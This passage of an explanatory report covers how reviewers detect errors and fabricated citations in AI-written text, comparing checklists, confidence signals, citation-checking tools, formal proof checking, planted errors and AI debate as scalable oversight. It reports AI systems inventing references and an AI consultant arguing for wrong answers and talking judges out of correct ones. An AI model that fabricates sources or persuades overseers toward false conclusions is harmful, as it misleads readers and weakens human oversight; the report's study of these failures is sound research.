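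The experts first read the answers and said aloud what was wrong with them. They then went through the answers again with 34 questions about specific kinds of error, which the researchers had drawn up from an earlier set of 68 answers. The table shows how many of the ten experts identified some of these errors at each stage. The second count seems to cover mainly problems the expert had not already raised.

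| Error in the AI's answer | Identified without the list | Identified with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Misunderstood the question | 8 | 1 |
| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Left out important details | 8 | 1 |
| Invented technical content | 3 | Not on the list |
| Invented numbers | 1 | 0 |
| Invented page, section or table numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Invented citation details | 1 | 8 |

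Without the list, the experts were good at judging the substance. One asked how engineers make diffractive optics, which bend light with fine patterns, and got an account of their properties and uses. The expert said that none of it was wrong but that it did not answer the question. Six of the ten experts noticed that the system had made something up, but at most three identified any given kind of fabrication.

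Invented citation details included false author names, journals and page numbers. Only one expert set out to check the citations. Others noticed mistakes by chance, such as an error in their own name. With the list, eight experts found invented citation details according to the paper's results table, although its text mentions only five. Even five would be a large increase.

The experts had the knowledge to find these errors. They had written the papers, and they compared the AI's answers with them, often down to individual figures and equations. They also didn't readily trust the system, and one wrote misleading questions to see whether it would go along with them. But they focused on the content of the answers and didn't check the citations. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the experts did not know AI systems often invent citations, and that checking the details would have taken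 too much of a limited session. The first reason is probably weaker now that invented citations have been in the news for years, but the second still applies.

The study has no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from reading the answers twice. But a second reading alone would not easily explain why the gain was so uneven. All ten experts had already noticed misinterpretations, so there was little room for improvement there. There was plenty of room on invented numbers, yet the list added nothing. The answers may also have contained few invented numbers. The researchers did not plant the errors, so the share of fabrications the experts missed is unknown, with or without the list.

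The setting also helped the list work. The system used Mixtral 8x7B, a small open model from 2023 that made many mistakes, so an expert who checked its citations soon found errors. With a system that invents one reference in 300, she might answer "no" to the same question hundreds of times in a row and start answering without looking. An author can also recognise false details about her own work from memory, while an expert who has never heard of the cited trial has to look it up.

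### Asking for one check

The 34 questions tired the experts, and a shorter list might be more practical. Ramirez, Chiaborelli and colleagues (2025), in *Do peer reviewers comment on reporting items as instructed by the journal?*, analysed the reviews of 533 manuscripts from two randomized experiments in which some reviewers got an email reminding them to check ten important details in reports and plans of clinical trials. Reviewers asked for clarification of 21.1% of the ten items with the reminder and 13.1% without it. The difference is less than one item per manuscript, but it shows that a simple email can direct reviewers' attention.

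Earlier analyses had found no improvement in the published papers. According to the new one, this was because journals rejected many of the manuscripts and authors did not make all the changes that reviewers requested. The difference shrank from 8 percentage points to 2.6 when the researchers counted only requests that led to adequate reporting in a published paper.

The extra requests do not seem to have been frivolous. In the published papers, authors reported 56% of the items queried by reminded reviewers and 53% of those queried by other reviewers. If the reminder had mainly produced pointless objections, authors would probably have acted on a smaller share of them. This evidence is indirect, because an author may make a needless change to satisfy a reviewer.

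Another option is to give the check to someone else. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of randomized trials. Checklists did not improve the final manuscripts, but adding a statistical reviewer did, by 0.58 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.98). That estimate comes from two trials at one Spanish journal, with only 105 manuscripts analysed between them.

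A statistician has extra skill as well as a narrower task, so the benefit may not carry over to someone who only checks references. But in the 1993 flight simulation experiment, volunteers caught nearly all of the automated system's failures when they had nothing else to do, which is another reason to make reference checking a separate task. A librarian or research assistant can find out whether a source exists without knowing much cardiology. The cardiologist would then need to read only the sources that might not support the claims they are cited for.

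### Reminders of how often the AI is wrong

Qazi's team is testing a prompt meant to influence how much readers trust the AI. In the team's first trial, wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy despite general training. The second trial involves 72 physicians and six written cases, and ChatGPT-5.1's advice on three of the cases contains planted errors. One group sees a reminder of the model's overall accuracy, then a color-coded signal of how much confidence to place in its advice on each case. The other group gets only the advice.

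The overall reminder may make a physician more or less suspicious, depending on what she believed before. If she assumed that the model was right 99% of the time, she has a reason to check more after learning that the figure is 85%, but she still doesn't know which advice to check. The reminder may therefore change how readily she accepts advice without making her better at telling good advice from bad. The signal for each case could help her tell them apart if it is accurate.

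The effect of nudges when advice is wrong needs to be separated from their effect when it is right. Suppose that nudges raise physicians' accuracy by 15 percentage points when the advice is wrong, but lower it by 5 points when the advice is right, because some physicians reject good suggestions. In a trial where half of the advice is wrong, average accuracy would rise by 5 points. In a clinic where 5% of the advice is wrong, it would fall by 4 points. Nudges would raise average accuracy here only if more than a quarter of the advice were wrong.

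A confidence signal can also be wrong. In another invented example, a reviewer has 300 references to check, 10 of them fabricated, and recognises every fabrication she opens. She opens 90 references at random if she has no signals, but with signals she opens every reference marked red and none marked green.

| Signal | Sources opened | Fabrications caught | Fabrications left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 3 | 7 |
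| Red for 80% of fabrications and 10% of sound references | 37 | 8 | 2 |
| Red for 20% of fabrications and 10% of sound references | 31 | 2 | 8 |

The good signal helps her catch far more fabrications with less than half the work. The poor signal is still better than chance, since 31 random checks would find only one fabrication. But she catches fewer than she did without it, because she no longer checks the references marked green. A fabrication she misses among them is also less likely to worry the next reader, who sees the same green mark.

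Even an accurate confidence signal can mislead experts if it rates only the claim and not the source cited for it. A model may rightly be confident that a drug prevents strokes and mark the sentence green, even though the trial it cites doesn't exist. The model is likely to be most confident about well-established claims, which most experts already believe, so the signal would discourage checking where agreement already does. To help experts catch invented sources, it would have to rate the reference separately from the claim.

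### Time and false alarms

A general warning can make a reviewer more suspicious without giving her any new information. The table covers the reviewer from the opening section, who had a sensitivity of 1.68 and whose criterion rose to 1 when she read a text she agreed with. Its figures are based on the assumptions that a warning brings her criterion back to 0 and that she judges references by how they look in the text, without opening them.

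| References | Criterion | Fabrications caught | Sound references flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, of which 10 are fabricated | 1 (no warning) | 4.4 | 3 |
| 100, of which 10 are fabricated | 0 (warning) | 8 | 18 |
| 300, of which 1 is fabricated | 1 (no warning) | 0.44 | 10 |
| 300, of which 1 is fabricated | 0 (warning) | 0.80 | 60 |

If it takes five minutes to clear a sound reference that she has flagged, she spends about 20 minutes on false alarms for each additional fabrication she finds in the first text and more than 11 hours in the second. The warning is therefore an efficient use of her time only when fabrications are common.

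The warning also works only if fabricated references look different from real ones. With the warning, she flags 26 of the 100 references in the first text. Looking up all 26 would take a little over two hours and confirm eight fabrications. If the fabrications were so well made that her sensitivity was zero, being more suspicious would not help her choose which references to look up, and 26 chosen at random would contain only 2.6 fabrications on average.

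An expert told to open every source and find the passage that supports the claim has to check each reference, regardless of how it looks. Checking 100 references at five minutes each would take her more than eight hours, but she should find nearly all of the invented works and rarely mistake a real work for an invented one, because a search usually settles whether a work exists. She could still misjudge whether a real paper supports the claim, and so miss errors or object to sound references.

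An expert told to look for fabrication would also no longer choose which sources to open based on what she already believes, but she could still read them generously. A cardiologist who is sure that a drug prevents strokes may open a real trial, see that it measured blood pressure rather than strokes, and decide that this is close enough.

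## Does it help to judge the support before seeing the conclusion?

To stop an expert from reading a source generously, an organisation can control what she knows when she judges it, or have someone else judge it.

### Writing down an answer first

Doctors and pilots use *cognitive forcing functions*, small obstacles that make a person stop and think when making a decision, such as a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them on 199 lay people who received advice from a simulated AI. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a similar-tasting replacement. The AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In one design, participants answered before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then revise their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds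 for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they asked.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Rated complexity (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing functions more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to a 30-second wait. It also suggests that answering first is a weak defence. If the people who did so started at the 49% accuracy of the group without AI and ended near the 27% average, they gave up almost half of their right answers after seeing a wrong suggestion.

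Participants found the forcing designs more complex than plain advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted writing, describes the same trade-off and warns that too much friction can overload people and worsen their work.

Answering first mainly reduces deference, which is consistent with the dermatology study, where physicians seemed to defer less when they made their own diagnosis first. It helps much less when a true claim has an invented source, because the AI text then matches the cardiologist's own answer and gives her no reason to look at the trial. Buçinca and colleagues expected that answering first would make people curious about the AI's reasons mainly when the AI disagreed with them.

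Writing down her answer could even make the cardiologist less careful. In 2018, Bharath Talluri and colleagues had people make a choice partway through a series of observations, and found that they then gave more weight to later observations that fitted the choice. The cardiologist might similarly become surer of her answer and readier to accept a source that seems to confirm it. She could reduce this risk by also writing down which studies she would cite. An unfamiliar trial in the AI text would then not match her list, even if its conclusion was the one she expected.

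### Hiding the conclusion

Some journals keep results from reviewers. In *Registered Reports*, a format that the journal *Cortex* introduced in 2013, reviewers assess the question and methods before the researchers collect any data, and the journal agrees to publish the results whatever they are. In results-blind review, the study is already finished, but the editor withholds its results from the reviewers.

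In 2021, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was confirmed in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Researchers may choose the format for hypotheses they are less sure of, which would explain some of the gap. The comparison shows that unwelcome results are published more often as Registered Reports, but it doesn't show that reviewers find more errors in them.

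Mahoney's experiment tested error detection more directly. Of the referees who saw no results, 36% noticed the accidental error. His rates for welcome and unwelcome results, 25% and 71%, allow a comparison. If 80% of a paper's referees like its conclusion and can see the results, the share who notice will be:

0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 71% = 34%

That is about the same as the rate with the results hidden. If the referees were evenly divided, 48% would notice with the results in view, so hiding them would lead to fewer detections. Mahoney's groups were too small to be conclusive, but hiding the conclusion removes both the leniency of people who like it and the suspicion of people who dislike it. This should make scrutiny more even, which addresses the agreement view, but it may not increase scrutiny overall.

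### Starting from the source

Forensic scientists have a related problem. An examiner who has seen a suspect's fingerprint may start to see its features in a smudged print from the crime scene. In 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the Justice Department's inspector general pointed to circular reasoning in the error, and the FBI's laboratory moved towards a more linear procedure partly in response.

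Itiel Dror and colleagues developed *linear sequential unmasking*, in which an examiner documents the features of the crime-scene print before seeing the suspect's. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that the rules limit which parts of this first analysis she may change afterwards and require her to record any change. An expanded version covers other kinds of evidence. It orders information by how biasing, objective and relevant it is, according to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, so a handwriting expert studies the disputed document before seeing anything the suspect wrote.

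The bias is well documented. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. In one experiment, Dror and colleagues gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had judged a match years earlier, but said it was the pair wrongly matched in the Mayfield case. Four of the five changed their answer. These results show that context sways examiners, but they don't show that unmasking makes examiners more accurate. *Decision-making at the crime scene*, a review of the research, finds it unclear how investigators could apply the expanded method at a crime scene.

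The method is easier to apply to references, because a coordinator can hand over a source without the AI's sentence. The cardiologist gets the paper and a neutral question, such as what it found about the drug and stroke. She writes a one-line answer with a page number, and only then reads the claim. For the trial that measured blood pressure, she would have written "strokes not measured" before seeing the claim. She could still decide that the trial was close enough to support it, but she would have to explain why in a record that others can read.

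Forensic examiners sometimes also get an *evidence line-up*, in which they must tell the right reference sample from several false ones. A reviewer could likewise get passages from four papers on the same subject and say which, if any, supports the claim. If she chose a paper that the AI text did not cite, the coordinator would have reason to recheck the cited one.

Summarizing a paper without seeing the AI's wording takes longer than glancing at a passage to see whether it fits, because the expert has to find the result herself. Her own opinion of the drug may also still influence her summary if the paper is ambiguous. A reader with no opinion about the drug would avoid that problem.

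### Software that looks for the source

A program can search a database for a title without judging the claim, so opinions, fatigue and good prose don't affect the result. Topaz and colleagues recommended automatic reference checks before peer review, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. They also proposed screening published papers, adding integrity information to article records and giving fabricated references their own category in research-integrity databases.

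Citation-checking programs already catch most invented references, as *Source or It Didn't Happen* found for CiteTracer. The tool in *Hallucination Detector* (2026) flagged 94 of 100 fabricated references that had passed peer review at NeurIPS 2025. It relied mostly on author names, and the six it missed each resembled a real paper in both title and authors.

False alarms are the larger problem. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five citation-checking tools on 104 references. Of these, 33 had a problem, such as a wrong title, mismatched authors or no traceable source. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good references. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms, 20, but missed 15 of the bad references.

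In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) compared more checkers on a larger benchmark. The last column of the table shows what share of flags would be correct if 2% of references were bad, which they consider a realistic rate for a conference.

| Checker | Bad references caught | Good references flagged | Flags that are right at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up of the document's identifier only | 22% | 4% | 9% |
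| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 48% | 5% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 92% | 16% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% | 4% |
| Rule-based program, then Sonnet 4.6 for unclear cases | 99% | 4% | 35% |
| RefChecker, in Badalova and Mayr's test | 97% | 51% | 4% |

GPT-5.1 did badly with databases because it tended to flag any reference missing from even one of them, although every database lacks many real papers. A better rule is to flag a reference only when several databases lack it, and to send other unclear cases to a person. The two-stage checker did best, but Kim and colleagues developed its first stage alongside the benchmark, so they treat its score as an upper limit. The models they tested are older than the best models of late 2026, which may do better.

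How useful a flag is depends on how many of the text's references are invalid. *GhostCite* (2026) used software to check references written by language models, about half of which were invalid. A hand check of 400 references that the software had flagged as invalid confirmed 392. This implies that the software wrongly flags about 2% of valid references. At that rate, only about half of its flags would be right in a text where 2% of references were invalid, even if it caught every invalid one.

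Someone must therefore look at each flag, which takes a few minutes. That is little work for one document but a lot for a conference with thousands of papers. *CiteCheck* (2026) shows one way to keep a language model's own beliefs out of this step. The program first retrieves a publication record, and the model only compares the reference with that record.

### Software that judges the support

Deciding whether a real source supports a claim is harder. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) points out that a citing sentence may combine several claims, frame the result differently from the source, or include material the source was never meant to support. Its method first rewrites the sentence as a claim the source could be expected to back, then looks for evidence. People may also disagree about what counts as misrepresentation. In *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), eight models split three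 to five over a sentence containing "device learning" where its source meant machine learning.

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), Leung, Lumer and colleagues had eight models judge 624 pairs of a claim and its cited source for relevance and support. One claim said that a Taylor series is a finite sum and cited a calculus textbook. The textbook is relevant because it discusses Taylor series, but it doesn't support the claim because it defines them as infinite sums. The models' F1 scores, which reach 1 only if a judge accepts all the good pairs and none of the bad ones, were 0.70 to 0.91 for relevance but only 0.65 to 0.75 for support. Differences between the models on support were within the margin of error, and the most expensive model was not clearly better than the cheap ones.

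Leung and colleagues had planted many errors, so only about 115 of the 624 claims had real support. If the judge with the best score, 0.75, makes equally many mistakes of each kind, it accepts 29 of the 509 unsupported claims (about 6%) and rejects 29 of the 115 supported ones (25%).

A language model may also be less neutral than a database. It has learned the field's accepted conclusions from its training data, so it could accept a weak source because the claim is true, much as an expert might. Leung and colleagues spread their claims over 25 subjects, from beekeeping to black holes, so that a judge's knowledge of one field would matter less. A direct test would give a model true and false claims with equally irrelevant sources and compare how often it accepted the sources for each kind of claim.

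### Computer-checked proof

Computer proof checking in mathematics is the extreme case of judging support without regard to what anyone believes. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write proofs in enough detail for a computer to verify every step. On 26 October 2026, Axiom Math released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

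Mathematicians had long accepted the theorem, and it is true, but the formal version exposed problems in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing assumptions, but 34 were more noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that Axiom found counterexamples to an assertion on which the theorem's 1986 proof depended. The theorem was still correct, and Axiom proved it another way. So specialists had relied for 40 years on a correct result with a faulty proof, although nobody had fabricated anything.

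Agreement, fluent prose and long hours don't affect a proof checker, but people still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it does. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement as defined is false. For the classification of finite simple groups, about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem says. Xena had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. The best evidence that those definitions are right is that the proof works.

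Xena also looked at 290 results that OpenAI had released with Lean code in October 2026. In about 38 cases, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily assume so. These cases resemble a real citation attached to a claim it doesn't support, since the proof is sound but proves something else.

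Proof checkers such as Lean can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one, since patched, that let Lean accept fabricated support for a true claim, in this case a very short bogus proof of the theorem.

Formal proof also takes a lot of work. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the result has 43.1 million lines. More importantly, formal proof covers only claims that follow from definitions and axioms. It can't establish that a trial took place or that it measured strokes, so someone still has to read the sources for a medical review.

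### Planting errors

If a person reads the sources, planted errors can keep her alert and show how many problems she misses. Airports test screeners in a similar way with *threat image projection*, in which an X-ray machine inserts a picture of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag. The screener responds as usual, and the machine then reveals that the weapon was a test.

Planting errors among the references targets lapses of attention and the low-prevalence effect. Adding ten planted errors to 300 references that contain one fabrication raises the error rate from 1 in 300 to about 1 in 28. Feedback probably matters too. In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people stay ready to report rare targets in later stretches without feedback. A reviewer should therefore learn soon afterwards which planted errors she missed. The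 extra suspicion will also lead her to flag some sound references.

Software engineers have used planted errors since the 1970s to estimate how many real ones remain. If a reviewer catches a share *h* of the planted errors and finds *f* real ones, then:

real errors remaining ≈ *f*(1 − *h*) / *h*

A reviewer who catches 8 of 10 planted errors and finds 4 real ones has probably missed about one more. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. *ScientistCrew* (2026) tested an AI auditor by pointing citations at the wrong papers and widening claims beyond their evidence. The auditor caught every planted error in three runs and raised no false alarms on the untouched citations. The models in Leung and colleagues' test did much worse, so the auditor may have succeeded partly because its planted errors were easier to find.

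An organisation can also use planted errors to measure the effect of agreement, by placing them in the support for both claims the reviewer believes and claims she doubts. The main danger is that a planted error might end up in the published text. A coordinator can prevent this by putting the errors only on the reviewer's worksheet.

### An illustration with 40 references

The following procedure combines these methods for an AI-written literature review. It is an untested illustration, and the times are guesses. It involves an expert, an assistant, and a reader who can follow research papers but has no strong views on the subject. The review makes 40 claims with one reference each, and 12 of those claims support its main conclusions.

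| Step | Who | What they see | What they don't see | What they record | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assistant | The full text | – | Each claim, and a neutral question about it | 40 min |
| 2 | Expert | The 40 questions | The AI text | Her answer, her confidence and the studies she would cite | 40 min |
| 3 | Existence checker, then assistant | The reference list | The expert's answers | Every flag and how the assistant resolved it | 25 min |
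| 4 | Support checker | Each claim and its source | The expert's answers | A verdict on each pair | – |
| 5 | Reader | A source and its question, then the claim | The full text, the software's verdicts and the expert's answers | A note on the source before seeing the claim, a verdict and any later change | 4 h 40 min |
| 6 | Expert | The full text with all notes and verdicts | – | Her decision, with a reason whenever she overrules the reader | 1 h |

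In step 3, the assistant can follow the rule from the manual checks in *HalluCitation Matters* (2026). He searches for the cited work by its link or identifier, then by its title. He treats it as nonexistent if he finds nothing, or if the closest match differs in at least two key details, such as authors and venue.

Suppose that four of the 40 references don't exist and another four are real but don't support their claims. If the software were as accurate as the two-stage checker in Kim and colleagues' benchmark, it would flag, on average, all four invented references and one or two good ones. If it had RefChecker's false-alarm rate, it would flag about 18 good ones, and step 3 would take almost two hours.

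That leaves 36 references. The reader opens all 12 sources behind the main conclusions, whether or not the support checker flags them. Among the other 24, she opens those the checker flags and a random quarter of the rest. If three of the four unsupportive sources are among these 24, and the checker has the error rates calculated above, it will flag about eight, including nearly all of the bad ones. She then opens another four at random, which gives the organisation a way to notice if the checker is missing something. The assistant also adds four planted errors to her worksheet, each a real paper that doesn't support the claim it is cited for. In total, she reads 28 sources at ten minutes each.

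If she recognised every unsupportive source, an average of only about 0.1 of the four planted errors would remain. If she recognised 75%, about one would remain. Her accuracy would then matter more than the software's, so it is worth measuring. The four errors in one review are too few to estimate it well, but 20 reviews would contain 80. If she caught 60 of those, her true rate would probably be between 65% and 83%.

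The procedure takes about seven and a half hours of work, compared with six hours and 40 minutes for an expert who opens all 40 sources herself at the same pace. But it takes only an hour and 40 minutes of the expert's time, which she spends on questions that need her knowledge, such as whether the review left out studies she listed in step 2.

She can still undo the reader's work in step 6 by deciding that a weak source is good enough. If the log shows over many reviews that she overrules the reader more often when the AI's claim matches her own earlier answer, the organisation can ask another specialist to settle those cases.

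## Does an opposing argument correct a reviewer who already believes?

An expert may accept a weak source because nothing in front of her suggests that she could be wrong. Psychologists have tried to prompt doubt by asking people to argue against their own views. AI researchers have similarly had one model argue against another.

### Considering the opposite

Lord and Lepper, who had worked on the 1979 death penalty experiment, later tested ways to reduce the bias it had revealed. In *Considering the opposite* (1984), they and Preston proposed that people judge unfairly because they don't think of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. One of their two experiments dealt with new evidence on social issues and the other with how people test their impressions of someone's personality. In both, they prompted participants to consider the opposite, either through direct instructions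 or through materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious. This reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

The technique also works on experts, at least for estimates. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) studied anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have seen. Experts' estimates shifted less when they first listed arguments against the number.

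Telling a reviewer to find counterarguments gives her a specific task, unlike telling her to be fair. Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, suggest that this task may work partly by making people less certain. If so, it could produce more false alarms, as a general warning does.

It also matters which opposing possibility a reviewer considers. A cardiologist who asks herself "What if this drug doesn't prevent strokes?" will search her memory, find little evidence against the drug, and probably keep her belief. If she asks "What if this trial doesn't exist?", her knowledge of the drug doesn't help, and she has to look the trial up.

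A colleague could play devil's advocate and raise the objections for her. But *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) says in its background section that people often argue badly for views they don't hold, and it suggests AI agents as an alternative. An AI system can produce a detailed case for either side on request.

### How debate and consultancy work

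Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* as a method of scalable oversight in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person or weaker AI system decides which is right. The method assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of debate in which each debater is assigned one of two statements to defend. Both write up to 100 words at the same time, read each other's arguments, and then reply, for three rounds in all. The judge states her answer and confidence before and after reading the debate.

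Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would be right 50% of the time. But an ordinary AI system argues for the answer it rates as most likely, and if it is right 90% of the time, a judge who always agreed with it would be too. Debate can therefore beat consultancy without beating simply trusting a good system. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method with human judges had beaten a modern leading model that chose its own answer.

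Debate has done best when the debaters can quote from a text that the judge can't see. Carro and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Julian Michael and colleagues in which debate beat consultancy under those conditions. A reviewer who hasn't opened a cited paper is in a similar position, and an opponent could quote the passage showing that the trial measured blood pressure instead of strokes. Results have been less consistent when the debaters and the judge have the same information.

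### Arguments for both answers

A reviewer of AI text also knows from the start which answer the AI favors, and this may bias her before she hears any opposing argument. Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments on people in that position and told them that the model was usually but not always right.

In the first experiment, 192 people without specialist knowledge each answered four two-choice questions. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first answer, questioned a language model and then answered again. The model's answer was right for three of each person's four questions. Before the conversation, half the participants also read two arguments that the model had written, one for each answer.

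Participants were right 55% of the time at first and 71% after talking to the model. They would have scored 75% by copying its answers. Participants who had read both arguments finished at 73% and the others at 69%, but reading both arguments had no significant effect on how much people improved.

The arguments made people follow the model less. The average shift would take someone from 50% confidence in the model's answer to about 74% with the arguments, and to about 83% without them. When the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more often right, although the researchers had not planned that analysis.

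However, the arguments didn't significantly help people match their trust to whether the model was right. People who read both arguments seem to have become more cautious in general. They also had worse Brier scores, which measure the squared error of stated probabilities, at 0.376 compared with 0.329. Confidently trusting a model that is usually right produces good scores on average, even though it doesn't help people catch the model's mistakes.

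Participants gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases in which the model's own answer was wrong. In 20 of those 72, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants noticed that the model contradicted itself or combined its replies to several questions. None of this would expose an invented trial that the model described consistently.

The second experiment gave people more time and web access. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and researched each question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the freelancers also got an AI-written list of points to investigate. The list didn't help. Freelancers who had it were right 73% of the time, and those without it were right 74% of the time. Specialists judged only about 40% of the suggested points likely to lead a non-expert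 in a useful direction.

After their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in a later group that earned $15 for every right answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have become more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. A reviewer could make the same mistake by opening three sound references and then trusting an invented fourth.

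The web may also have misled participants, since easily found pages may be unclear on the questions that the AI gets wrong. Another ten people did the research without seeing the AI's answers and also averaged 73%, but that group is too small to show whether seeing an answer first caused the errors. Participants in the main experiment who reported medical or legal experience did not do significantly better than the rest, although such experience may fall well short of expertise.

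### Judges with opposite beliefs about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) selected judges from 650 candidates based on their prior beliefs about COVID-19, choosing 34 people with mainstream views and 34 skeptics. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o served as the debaters and the consultant, and the researchers gave it reference sources to cite.

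| Judges | Right before and after debate | Right before and after consultancy | Debate's final lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 |

The improvements reported in the abstract, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for skeptics, are debate's leads over consultancy. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The lead was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate. The lead among skeptics was not statistically significant.

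The consultancy sessions show what happens when a judge and an AI adviser make the same mistake:

| | Judge was wrong at first: share who ended up right | Judge was right at first: share who stayed right |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant argued for the judge's first answer | 19% | 90% |
| Consultant argued against it | 75% | 49% |

Judges seldom corrected a mistake when the consultant defended it, but they usually changed their minds when the consultant argued for the right answer. However, a consultant arguing for the wrong answer also persuaded about half of the judges who had the right answer to abandon it.

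Among mainstream judges, debate corrected about 43% of wrong first answers and overturned about 13% of right ones. An adviser arguing for the truth would correct more mistakes, but a judge doesn't know in advance whether her adviser is right.

Debate corrected 62% of the wrong answers that judges had given with low confidence, but only 33% of those they had given with high confidence. An expert is likely to be confident about claims she already accepts, so she may resemble the high-confidence judges.

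### Weaker beliefs, and judges that are AI systems

Carro and colleagues chose scientific topics on which most people have only weak opinions. Each participant first picked one of two general statements, for example that humans have built reliable supersonic aircraft or that they have not. This let the researchers balance how many participants began with right and wrong beliefs. Participants then judged a more specific pair of statements before and after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

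The five experiments had 507 human judges in total, but the main debate result comes from 92 of them.

| Condition | Number | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 judges | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, all judges | 92 judges | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, right general belief | 47 judges | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, wrong general belief | 45 judges | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Majority vote after debate | 72 groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
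| Vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% |

After the debate, nineteen judges switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched from the right answer to the wrong one. Consultancy didn't make judges more accurate, but it raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

Of the 36 judges who held the wrong general belief and started with the wrong specific answer, 13 switched to the right one. The other 23 kept the wrong answer after reading three rounds of argument against it.

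The debate group also started 10 points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. It finished about 9 points ahead, with a 95% confidence interval of about −6 to 24 by a standard calculation. The evidence that the debate group improved is therefore stronger than the evidence that debate works better than consultancy. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and did not ask specialists to verify them.

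*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found with 369 participants that persuasive wording can also shift a debate's verdict, regardless of which side is right.

When AI systems acted as judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, but the drop was not statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and the stronger models probably already had most of the facts. An expert reviewer is also likely to know most of the facts in her field, so she may gain less from a debate about a conclusion than the lay judges did.

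### When more judges help

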